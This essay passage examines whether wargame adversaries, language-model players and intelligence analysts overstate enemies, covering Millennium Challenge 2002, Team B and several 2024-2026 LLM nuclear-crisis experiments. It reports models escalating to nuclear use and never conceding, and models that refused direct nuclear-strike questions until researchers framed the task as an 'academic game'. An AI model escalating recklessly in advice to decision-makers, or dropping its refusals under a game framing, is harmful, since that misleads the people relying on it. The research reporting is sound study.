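*Politically unthinkable* (2024) asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios when they haven't been used in practice since 1945, and argues that designers should include the political factors visible in real crises. This criticism partly applies to the Taiwan game, because leaving out politics removes some of the reasons for restraint. But no nuclear power has yet lost an invasion on this scale against another nuclear power, so the record since 1945 contains few cases, if any, that match the position of those 12 China teams. It therefore can't show that they overstated China's willingness to take risks.

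### When role-players predict real decisions

If role-players generally favoured the dramatic option, their decisions should be poor predictions of what real parties do. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, tested the accuracy of such predictions in a 2002 study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. He wrote descriptions of six real conflicts, disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them, and asked people to choose among several possible outcomes. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a museum occupation by protesting artists, and a demand by American football players for a share of their league's revenue.

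Some participants read the description and judged what would happen. Twenty-one game theorists made predictions using whatever their expertise suggested. The remaining participants, mostly students, took the roles of the people in the conflict and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and Green treated their decision as the forecast. Averaged over the six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent, and the role-plays 64 percent.

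A later study by Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2011) helps explain the difference. They asked people to think carefully about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision, without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 percent of the time and other students 33 percent, little better than the 28 percent expected from guessing. Role-players who interacted with one another were right 60 percent of the time on the same nine conflicts. The improvement seems to come from having to deal with another person who wants something different.

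This is a problem for exercises in which a Red player sits apart and announces what the gang does next, because that player is mostly doing what Green and Armstrong's unsuccessful forecasters did. A Red team that has to bargain with a victim, keep its own members in line and respond to real counter-moves is closer to the format that worked.

Commentators in the same journal objected that six conflicts were too few and that Green hadn't selected them at random, so another set might have given a different ranking of the methods. Accuracy also varied widely between conflicts. In the artists' protest, fewer than a third of the role-plays matched what happened, though the other methods did even worse. Green knew the real outcomes when he wrote the descriptions and lists of options, so he might have included hints, but these should have helped every method, not just role-play.

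The larger difficulty in applying these results to adversaries is the kind of conflict. Students can imagine fairly well what a nurse or an employer wants, but they know much less about a criminal gang or a foreign general staff. A multiple-choice list also prevents them from inventing a fantastic move. Nor do the accuracy rates show which way the errors went. If most of the wrong role-plays ended more dramatically than the real conflicts did, a method that was right 64 percent of the time could still exaggerate. Green's work is good evidence that role-playing can be realistic and that it beats some obvious alternatives, but it doesn't show that a Red in a security exercise is usually realistic.

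### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of a bold Red is Millennium Challenge, an exercise held in July and August 2002 by US Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for developing new ways of fighting. The exercise cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with live forces at bases across the United States. Blue was to use new concepts that relied on superior information and rapid, precise attacks. Red was an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf region, led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Before the exercise began, General William Kernan, the head of the command, said publicly that Red was free to win.

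Blue sent its fleet into the Gulf and delivered an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack and decided to strike first. He expected Blue to listen to his radio and telephone traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier, launched aircraft with light signals and hid messages in the call to prayer. Small boats and civilian vessels moved near the fleet without appearing to threaten it. Red then fired more missiles from land, ships and aircraft than the fleet's defences could handle, while explosive-laden boats attacked at close range. Within minutes Blue had lost 16 or 19 vessels, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier and most of its amphibious ships. In a real war, around 20,000 people might have died.

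The controllers restored the ships and restarted the game because thousands of real soldiers and Marines were waiting to carry out landings that made no sense without a fleet. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision, saying it was better to revive Blue than to leave it idle for the remaining 13 days.

The controllers' next decisions are harder to defend. By Van Riper's account, they told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to use chemical weapons or shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He then found that the controllers were giving his chief of staff instructions that contradicted his own. Six days into the exercise he gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser, and Blue went on to win.

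Officers at Joint Forces Command denied at the time that anyone had rigged the result. The command later conceded in its own report, which Micah Zenko quotes in *Red Team* (2015), that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". Little dispute remains that Red lost its freedom in the second half.

The dispute about the first half is whether the attack was possible. Van Riper's critics say that some of his boats were too small to carry the missiles they fired, and that his motorcycle couriers delivered orders as fast as radio. They also say that the simulation put Blue's ships far too close to shore, because the simulated fleet had to fit around the live exercise, and that the ships' defences didn't work as they should have. On this view Red beat a computer model, much like the naval officer who used the length of the turns to work out when missiles were coming.

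These objections come mostly from recollections and retellings, and it is hard to know how much of the result each would explain. Van Riper's defenders can point to real attacks that resemble parts of his plan. In 2000, two men in a small boat full of explosives crippled the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. In 2006, the Lebanese group Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a missile fired from the shore. The ship's automatic defences were off because the crew didn't expect such an attack.

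Those cases make the individual weapons believable and show that a modern navy can be caught unprepared, but each involved a single ship. Van Riper's plan needed dozens of boats, aircraft and launchers to act within minutes of one another along a whole coast, with hardly any radio traffic. If the attack overstated what a real adversary could do, it most likely overstated the coordination. Real couriers get lost or arrive late, and the crews waiting for them would have had trouble keeping to the schedule. The public accounts don't establish whether such delays would have saved the carrier or only a few of the smaller ships.

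Adjudication may have been too lenient with Red at first and too strict later. If the critics are right about the boats and the couriers, the simulation and the umpires let an impossible attack succeed. The controllers later stopped Red from firing at transport aircraft, which any country with working air defences could at least try. The second mistake doesn't correct the first, because someone who remembers the sunken fleet may still think a regional power could destroy an American carrier group in ten minutes. Someone who reads that Blue won may also think the new concepts worked against an enemy that was fighting back.

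## Do language models make more restrained adversaries than people?

A language model has no career to protect, doesn't get bored between turns and gains nothing from impressing a room of officials. If such motives make Red dramatic, organisers could remove them by having a model play the adversary. They also have practical reasons to use a model. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, point out that a realistic human Red takes experienced staff, long preparation and constant attention from instructors. A model can play hundreds of games in a few hours.

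But a model's prompt can hint at what the host wants, just as a briefing can, and the model also learned to write from human texts about war. Removing the audience might therefore leave much of the tendency to dramatise in place.

### A border dispute played three ways

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a small wargame they ran with AI players at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. Red and Blue were nuclear-armed states whose long and bitter border dispute had turned into a military crisis. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. Over several turns, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

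League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Both states again found a way out, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

This is weak evidence that the goal matters more than the weapons. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and don't name the model. They also don't say whether Red kept its new weapons in the final version, so the effect may have come from the goal and the weapons together.

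They had expected far more escalation, partly because of a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues). It had five models run simulations in which eight countries chose from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same US-China crisis to models and to national-security experts, and the models' responses could be more aggressive. Unlike the later experiments, it compared models directly with people, but its models are now old and its game had no nuclear options.

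### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the most quoted of the newer experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

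In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike. In 76 percent, at least one side reached 850, the score for threatening to destroy cities. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when losing. Their mildest choice, made about 7 percent of the time, was to return their forces to their positions before the crisis. Officials playing their own government in Cold War games were far more restrained.

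The 95 percent figure probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. A game could count as nuclear use because of a threat, since two of the actions that score above 450 are only threats. It could also count because of an accident, since the rules included accidents that replaced between 5 and 15 percent of nuclear-level actions with something more extreme. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

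The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned little territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted to gain more from such threats had a reason to use a nuclear weapon.

Some of the prompts strongly encouraged dramatic play. They described one of the two leaders as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic". In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing stated that the enemy was about to attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A human Red player who launched the missiles after getting these instructions would hardly be exaggerating the role.

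Payne replies to this kind of objection that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities in the same scenario. The prompts clearly allowed restraint, but some models showed more of it than others.

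GPT-5.2 was also much bolder in games with a deadline, where its median highest score per game was 900, compared with 175 in games without one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents this "deadline effect" as one of the findings most relevant to policy. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

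### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 has also taken part in two other experiments, which makes it possible to see how much its restraint depends on the game.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make a single decision. Each model advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, and a launch would eliminate Beta immediately with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt didn't mention deaths. Touchent ran every version 30 times.

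For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, each with a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker. Eight models chose among five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models gave about 380,000 answers in total, including those to further scenarios on topics such as arms control.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
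|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Scored 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12–20 turns | Scored 450 or more in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise a country that expects to win and faces no retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers |

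Payne's percentages aren't directly comparable with the others, because a long game gives a model more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. But Touchent counted single answers, as did Jensen and colleagues, and the same model still went from almost always launching in one experiment to almost never in the other. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar gap.

Touchent deliberately made launching the best move under the rules. In one run, part of GPT-5.2's justification for launching was that the rules set no penalty for doing so. People had behaved in much the same way when playing the RAND mathematicians' board game.

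In the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, models chose to threaten force much more often than to use it. Threats made up between 8 and 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nobody has put the same questions to human experts, so we can't tell whether people would choose threats more or less often.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Four explanations for escalation come up repeatedly: training text full of conflict, prompts that signal a game, instructions to win, and menus that offer extreme actions. Only the instruction to win has had anything close to a direct test, in the handful of runs by League and Dawson.

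In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that training text could explain why models escalate. They say the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on these texts would have a distorted picture of how leaders decide. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would require training otherwise identical models on different texts, which none of these experiments did. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, said that models seem to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that her team didn't really know why.

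Training text can also make a model repeat history. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France made the reckless but unoriginal move of invading Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game.

Touchent's main experiment offers some indirect evidence about training text. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. With the English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when it had to reason in English and in 37 percent when it had to reason in Japanese. Because the prompt was in English both times, a faulty translation of it can't explain the drop. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. But five of the nine models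 launched in most runs regardless of language, so this explanation doesn't cover all of them.

The results of the same experiment were sensitive to small changes in wording. With an English prompt, Claude's launch rate rose from 40 percent to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to do all analysis in English.

There is less evidence on whether models escalate because they recognise a game. Touchent called the task an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The label evidently made them willing to play, but Touchent kept both the label and the instruction to win in every version, so the effect of either on the launch rate is unknown.

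Researchers have done more to test prompts that encourage restraint. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. On their escalation scale, starting peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60. The average country scored 6.37. When the prompt also told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average fell to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from about six out of some 2,560 to none.

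Elbaum and Panter got a similar improvement just by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Going from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score to 3.33, so some of what looks like boldness in a model may be chance. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

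However, a calmer Red isn't necessarily more accurate. If an organiser adjusts the prompt until Red behaves reasonably, Red's restraint reflects what the organiser already assumed about the adversary.

Prompts can also make models escalate more. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played six parties, including Russia, in 3,604 games about American pressure on Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the prospect of American coercion. In the English-language games, stressing Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back nearly to its usual level. Jensen and colleagues found weaker effects when they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option. Three of their eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons significantly more often, by at most 8 percentage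 points.

Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This matters for exercises because Red is much more likely to be North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference a bias, since nuclear states have different doctrines. But in an earlier benchmark by Jensen's team, models were most aggressive as the United States or Britain, so organisers can't rely on a standard correction.

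Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the menu for a small sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, but across all topics most of the alternatives they gave resembled one of the listed options. This makes it less likely that the models strongly preferred something milder than the menu offered. It doesn't show whether offering a nuclear strike makes a model more likely to choose one. Payne's menu had many peaceful options, and the models ignored nearly all of them.

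League and Dawson have proposed an experiment that would settle much of this. It would run one fixed version of a model in one scenario, varying only whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

### Models in military games

Panda and Reddie's more basic objection to model-played adversaries is that a game played only by models produces data about models, whereas human leaders still make the decisions in real crises. They would rather have a model help a human Red think through the adversary's options. League and Dawson reply that future leaders will probably decide with AI advice, so the behaviour of models is worth studying in its own right. That is a good reason to run such games, but it doesn't make a model a reliable stand-in for a particular general staff or criminal gang.

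In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations with a model that could draw on military doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional war. Human players behaved similarly in Keay's tabletop exercises and in the Taiwan games where Chinese teams used nuclear weapons to save a failing invasion. But Keay doesn't name the model or give figures, and the agreement is weaker evidence if the wargame findings supplied to the model already contained this pattern.

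Policy organisations have begun to use models in this way. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate variations on a tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon. One variation had China strike Guam with a nuclear weapon, so the designers had chosen the adversary's most dramatic move before the model did anything.

The US Marine Corps is trying a different kind of AI adversary. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that it scheduled an online competition from December 2026 to April 2027, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The opponent, built by the company Strategy Robot, uses game-theory techniques to look for strong moves and adapts during the game. The only language model the announcement mentions is in a tool that helps players review their performance.

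This opponent has no audience to please, but it is meant to outmanoeuvre the players, not to behave like a particular navy. It may well coordinate its forces better than any real staff could, which would make it useful for practice but a poor guide to what an actual enemy would manage.

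## Do intelligence analysts overestimate adversaries?

Human Reds get much of their picture of the adversary from intelligence analysts, and sometimes analysts play Red themselves, as Sullivan and the US Navy's dedicated team did. Analysts are supposed to be accurate, and they don't need to entertain other players. If they overstate adversaries anyway, improving how players behave won't be enough to make exercises realistic. The Cold War offers the best evidence, because we can compare what American analysts believed with the Soviet records that have since become public.

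### Seeing a plan where there was confusion

In 1968 the political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesised that governments see one another's behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". A government's policy may come from internal bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions. Outsiders see only the result, so they look for a sensible plan that would explain it, even though they know no such plan would explain what their own government does.

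Jervis gives the example of Samoa in the late 1880s. The American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands while their agents there kept provoking each other. Each tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. He also cites a study of the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined, so at least one was wrong.

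Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, applied the same idea to his former colleagues at the CIA. In the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, he compares an analyst to a storyteller who must build a coherent plot from fragments. Accidents, blunders and badly executed orders do not fit the plot. Analysts know these happen, but evidence of them seldom arrives in time and often emerges only in memoirs and opened archives. During the Second World War, Londoners chose where to live based on theories about where German bombs would fall next, but the hits later turned out to be close to random.

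Analysts could make the same mistake with criminal gangs. Four break-ins at electricity companies in one month could be the work of one well-organised gang, or of four gangs that had bought the same tool. If an analyst mistakenly reports a campaign by one gang, the next exercise will have a Red that can coordinate four attacks.

Jervis and Heuer support the hypothesis with historical examples and general psychology, but neither measured how much analysts overstate coordination. Heuer says only that the bias "presumably" affects analysts' work, and he notes that they see more evidence of real plots than most people do.

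### The bomber and missile gaps

Estimates of capability can be checked numerically. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared early American estimates of Soviet forces with what the Soviet Union actually built. The largest errors were in the estimates of bombers and intercontinental missiles.

| What analysts forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
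| Heavy bombers (forecasts of 1955–57) | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Refuelling tankers by 1959 (forecast of 1954) | 850 | About 70 |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 (forecast of December 1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |

Analysts had little information about the Soviet Union and filled the gaps with pessimistic assumptions. Garthoff explains that this seemed prudent because underestimating the Soviets could bring disaster, while overestimating them would only lead to unnecessary precautions. Nobody asked directly whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. As a result, the estimates mixed forecasts with stress tests, and readers couldn't easily tell which was which.

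The agencies also disagreed. Air Force intelligence, whose service flew bombers and was building missiles, gave the highest missile forecasts. In June 1961 it expected up to 1,450 Soviet missiles by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union didn't reach until 1971. The Army and Navy gave much lower and more accurate figures. This fits the idea that analysts favour estimates that help their own service. But State Department intelligence, which had no missile force to promote, gave forecasts nearly as high as the Air Force's, so at least part of the disagreement may have been sincere.

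Garthoff also lists underestimates from the 1950s, including those of Soviet military spending, the number of medium bombers and, early in the decade, the size of the army.

### The Team B experiment

By the mid-1970s many critics thought that American intelligence had become complacent. Some of them sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. In 1975 the board proposed that outsiders reassess the Soviet threat using the CIA's own data. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. In 1976 three outside groups, together known as Team B, began working alongside the government's analysts. Two of the groups studied technical questions, and the third and most famous studied Soviet objectives.

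Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third group. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired head of military intelligence, and it was advised by Paul Nitze, a veteran of nuclear policy, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms-control official, among others. Their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly stated that the organisers had chosen members known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one. The group had at most twelve weeks to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied.

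They concluded that Soviet leaders sought global hegemony, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might be most threatening around 1980 to 1983. They accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, because the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear war as mutual suicide.

Hardly any Soviet behaviour could have counted against this conclusion. Team B took bold actions as confirmation. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union was usually cautious, but attributed this to its leaders' realistic view that the balance of power was still against them, and expected them to become bolder once the balance improved.

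Team B reasoned similarly about submarine detection. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had seen no such systems in service. Team B found their absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some.

Failing to find a system is normally evidence, though perhaps weak, that it doesn't exist. Suppose analysts start with a 20 percent chance that the system exists, and would miss a real one half the time. The chance that it exists and they see nothing is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance that it doesn't exist and they see nothing is 0.8. After an unsuccessful search, they should therefore lower their estimate to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 percent. The heavy spending justified a higher starting estimate, but the unsuccessful search should still have lowered it. Team B had a stronger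 case when it objected to the official view that the Soviet Union had little chance of success for ten years, and asked for a neutral scientific review.

Team B conceded that the evidence suggested the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, had a role against Europe and China. The planes flew fairly short missions, and the Soviet Union had few tankers to refuel them. But Team B argued that the planes had refuelling equipment, so they could reach America if Soviet leaders wanted them to. It supported this with a comparison that is itself close to mirror-imaging, citing an American bomber of limited range that the United States planned to use against Soviet targets.

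Team B forecast "perhaps 500" Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, puts the actual number that year at 235. A Soviet promise in 1979 to build no more than 30 a year may explain part of the difference.

### How accurate were Soviet missiles?

Missile accuracy allows a better test. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used a Soviet defence official's papers to check American estimates of the first Soviet missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets. The official American estimate had been that half the warheads would land within about 470 metres of their targets. After one of the Team B panels challenged that figure, later estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700 metres.

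The original estimate had therefore already overrated the missiles, and the correction overrated them further, so even a courteous, well-run debate can make an estimate less accurate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), praised the technical panels as the most rewarding part of the experiment, but it was judging how the teams worked and deliberately didn't assess whose estimates were right.

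These differences matter because a missile's chance of destroying a hardened silo depends heavily on its accuracy. If a warhead must land within *R* metres of a silo to destroy it, and its accuracy is *C* metres, its chance of success is roughly 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²). If *R* is 400 metres, the chance is 50 percent when *C* is 400 metres and 23 percent when *C* is 650. Two warheads per silo would destroy 75 percent of the silos in the first case and 41 percent in the second.

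American analysts also overestimated the accuracy of the next, upgraded missiles, putting it at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. In 1981 the official estimate was that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's missile silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991.

Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union probably never tried to acquire the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. The records are stronger evidence of Soviet capability than of intent, since a country can fail to build what it wants, and better accuracy was one of the main goals of the upgrade. Podvig therefore also relies on Soviet debates about strategy and on interviews with Soviet officers, who had reasons after the Cold War to describe their plans as defensive.

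### Was Team B right about complacency?

Two senators defended Team B in statements attached to the committee's report. Malcolm Wallop pointed out that official analysts had first judged that the Soviet Union wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, then that it wouldn't go far beyond it, and had been wrong both times. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official view, because the purpose was to find out why that view had been wrong. He suggested that a similar experiment in 1962 could have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

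The CIA's internal reply, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that analysts put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought. The National Institute for Public Policy argues in *From the Archives* (2025) that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments.

These are good reasons to let outsiders challenge official analysts, but weaker reasons to choose only pessimists and ask them whether the threat could be worse. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Wallop replied that this criticism ignored whether the pessimists were right, a question the committee had left open.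 The Soviet records now suggest that the pessimists were right about the size of the build-up but wrong about how well the missiles worked.

### A first strike without a motive

Nitze and William Van Cleave, another Team B member, also promoted a scenario that influenced American nuclear debates for years. In it, the Soviet Union would destroy America's land-based missiles, bombers on airfields and submarines in port, then threaten to destroy American cities unless the United States agreed to a ceasefire. *Politically unthinkable* examines what the scenario's supporters thought the Soviet Union would gain, and finds very little. Some mentioned driving the United States out of Europe, and others only a "coercive advantage". According to a 1982 draft briefing for President Reagan, there was no way to predict how such an attack might come about.

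Critics at the time mostly argued about technology. They pointed out that land-based missiles carried less than 20 percent of the American nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, so thousands of these weapons would survive. Supporters answered that Soviet civil defence could limit the damage from retaliation. But evacuating the cities would have taken three days to a week, which would have warned the United States of an attack that depended on surprise.

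*Politically unthinkable* proposes also testing such scenarios with political questions. What would the leaders gain that they couldn't get without nuclear weapons? What has changed enough to make them abandon decades of restraint? Who would make the decision, and what kind of world would they expect afterwards? Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games about Berlin, found it extremely hard to write a believable path to nuclear war.

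The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn once asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible to use. A missing motive therefore can't prove that an attack won't happen. But it does show that many American planners had worked out what the Soviet Union could do and then assumed it might be willing to do it.

Soviet officials made a similar inference. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, almost all of those interviewed recalled believing that the United States was preparing a first strike. They had seen that American silos were poorly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike.

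### Red cells and thriller writers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government looked for people who would think of threats that ordinary analysts had missed. The CIA's director, George Tenet, created a Red Cell to write short, provocative papers for senior officials. The new Department of Homeland Security ran an Analytic Red Cell programme that brought in outsiders, including the thriller writers Brad Meltzer and Brad Thor, to imagine how terrorists might attack. Meltzer recalled that officials gave participants a target and asked how they would destroy it.

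Thriller writers make their living from gripping plots, and this task gave them no reason to write differently. A writer who answered that most terrorists would try something simple and fail would have seemed a poor choice to invite. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the writers' plots with later attacks, so we can't tell how realistic the plots were. They were still useful for listing possibilities, as long as somebody else judged how likely each one was.

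Provocative analysis doesn't always make the enemy more frightening, though. WikiLeaks published two papers by the CIA's Red Cell in 2010. One was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and the other about how to keep Europeans in favour of the war in Afghanistan. Neither was about a brilliant adversary, although two leaked papers may not be typical.

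Military red teams had a different problem, which was getting planners to act on their warnings. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes working on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. Her team warned that Afghan government forces might not hold off the Taliban and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, might last longer than planners expected. The Taliban took over in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Planners had acknowledged both possibilities, but nothing required them to change their plans or even tell the commander. Gerber is defending her own profession and chose two cases in which her team did well, but in both the planners had underestimated the adversary.

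### Attacks that analysts missed

The most famous intelligence failures are also underestimates. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. According to Roberta Wohlstetter's account, which Jervis cites, Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. Washington also wrongly believed that Short had seen the decoded Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack. Pearl Harbor was therefore partly a failure to pass on information, as well as a misjudgement of Japan's willingness to take risks.

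The 1973 war in the Middle East is a clearer case of analysts misjudging an adversary. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. Analysts saw Egyptian troops gathering at the Suez Canal but interpreted the buildup as an exercise. They were right that Egypt couldn't defeat Israel outright, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, only wanted to cross the canal, hold some ground and force negotiations. The analysts who thought war was unlikely had also gained credibility that spring, when Israel called up some of its forces and no attack came.

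The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. American aviation-security analysts had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but thought it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. They assumed that terrorists would want what earlier hijackers had wanted. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, told the commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. His example is probably the best argument for consulting novelists, although it doesn't show how many other thriller plots would have been false leads.

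### Which mistake is more common?

A list of famous failures can't show whether analysts overestimate adversaries, because unexpected attacks lead to inquiries and books, while predicted attacks that never come are soon forgotten. Suppose analysts assess 200 crises, of which 10 end in an attack. They miss 4 of the 10 attacks and raise a false alarm in 38 of the other 190 crises. If historians write about all 4 missed attacks but only 2 of the false alarms, readers will think that analysts usually underestimate threats, although false alarms were more than nine times as common as missed attacks. In another sense, the analysts did underestimate threats, since they missed 40 percent of the attacks and raised a false alarm in only 20 percent of the crises that ended without one.

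It can also be hard to tell whether a warning was a false alarm. If it leads a government to mobilise and the enemy then calls off its attack, the warning will look mistaken. Hindsight distorts the record too. *Why Bad Things Happen*, published by the CIA, notes that critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have judged the evidence.

Jervis thought governments saw nonexistent threats more often than they missed real ones, but he offered this as an impression and gave no count. He added that overestimating threats might be sensible if missing an attack would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

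In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made by American defence secretaries in the 1960s, with the actual numbers. In 42 cases, the actual number was above the top of the forecast range. His series began after the missile gap, so it left out the worst overestimates. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts and reportedly found that those from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces.

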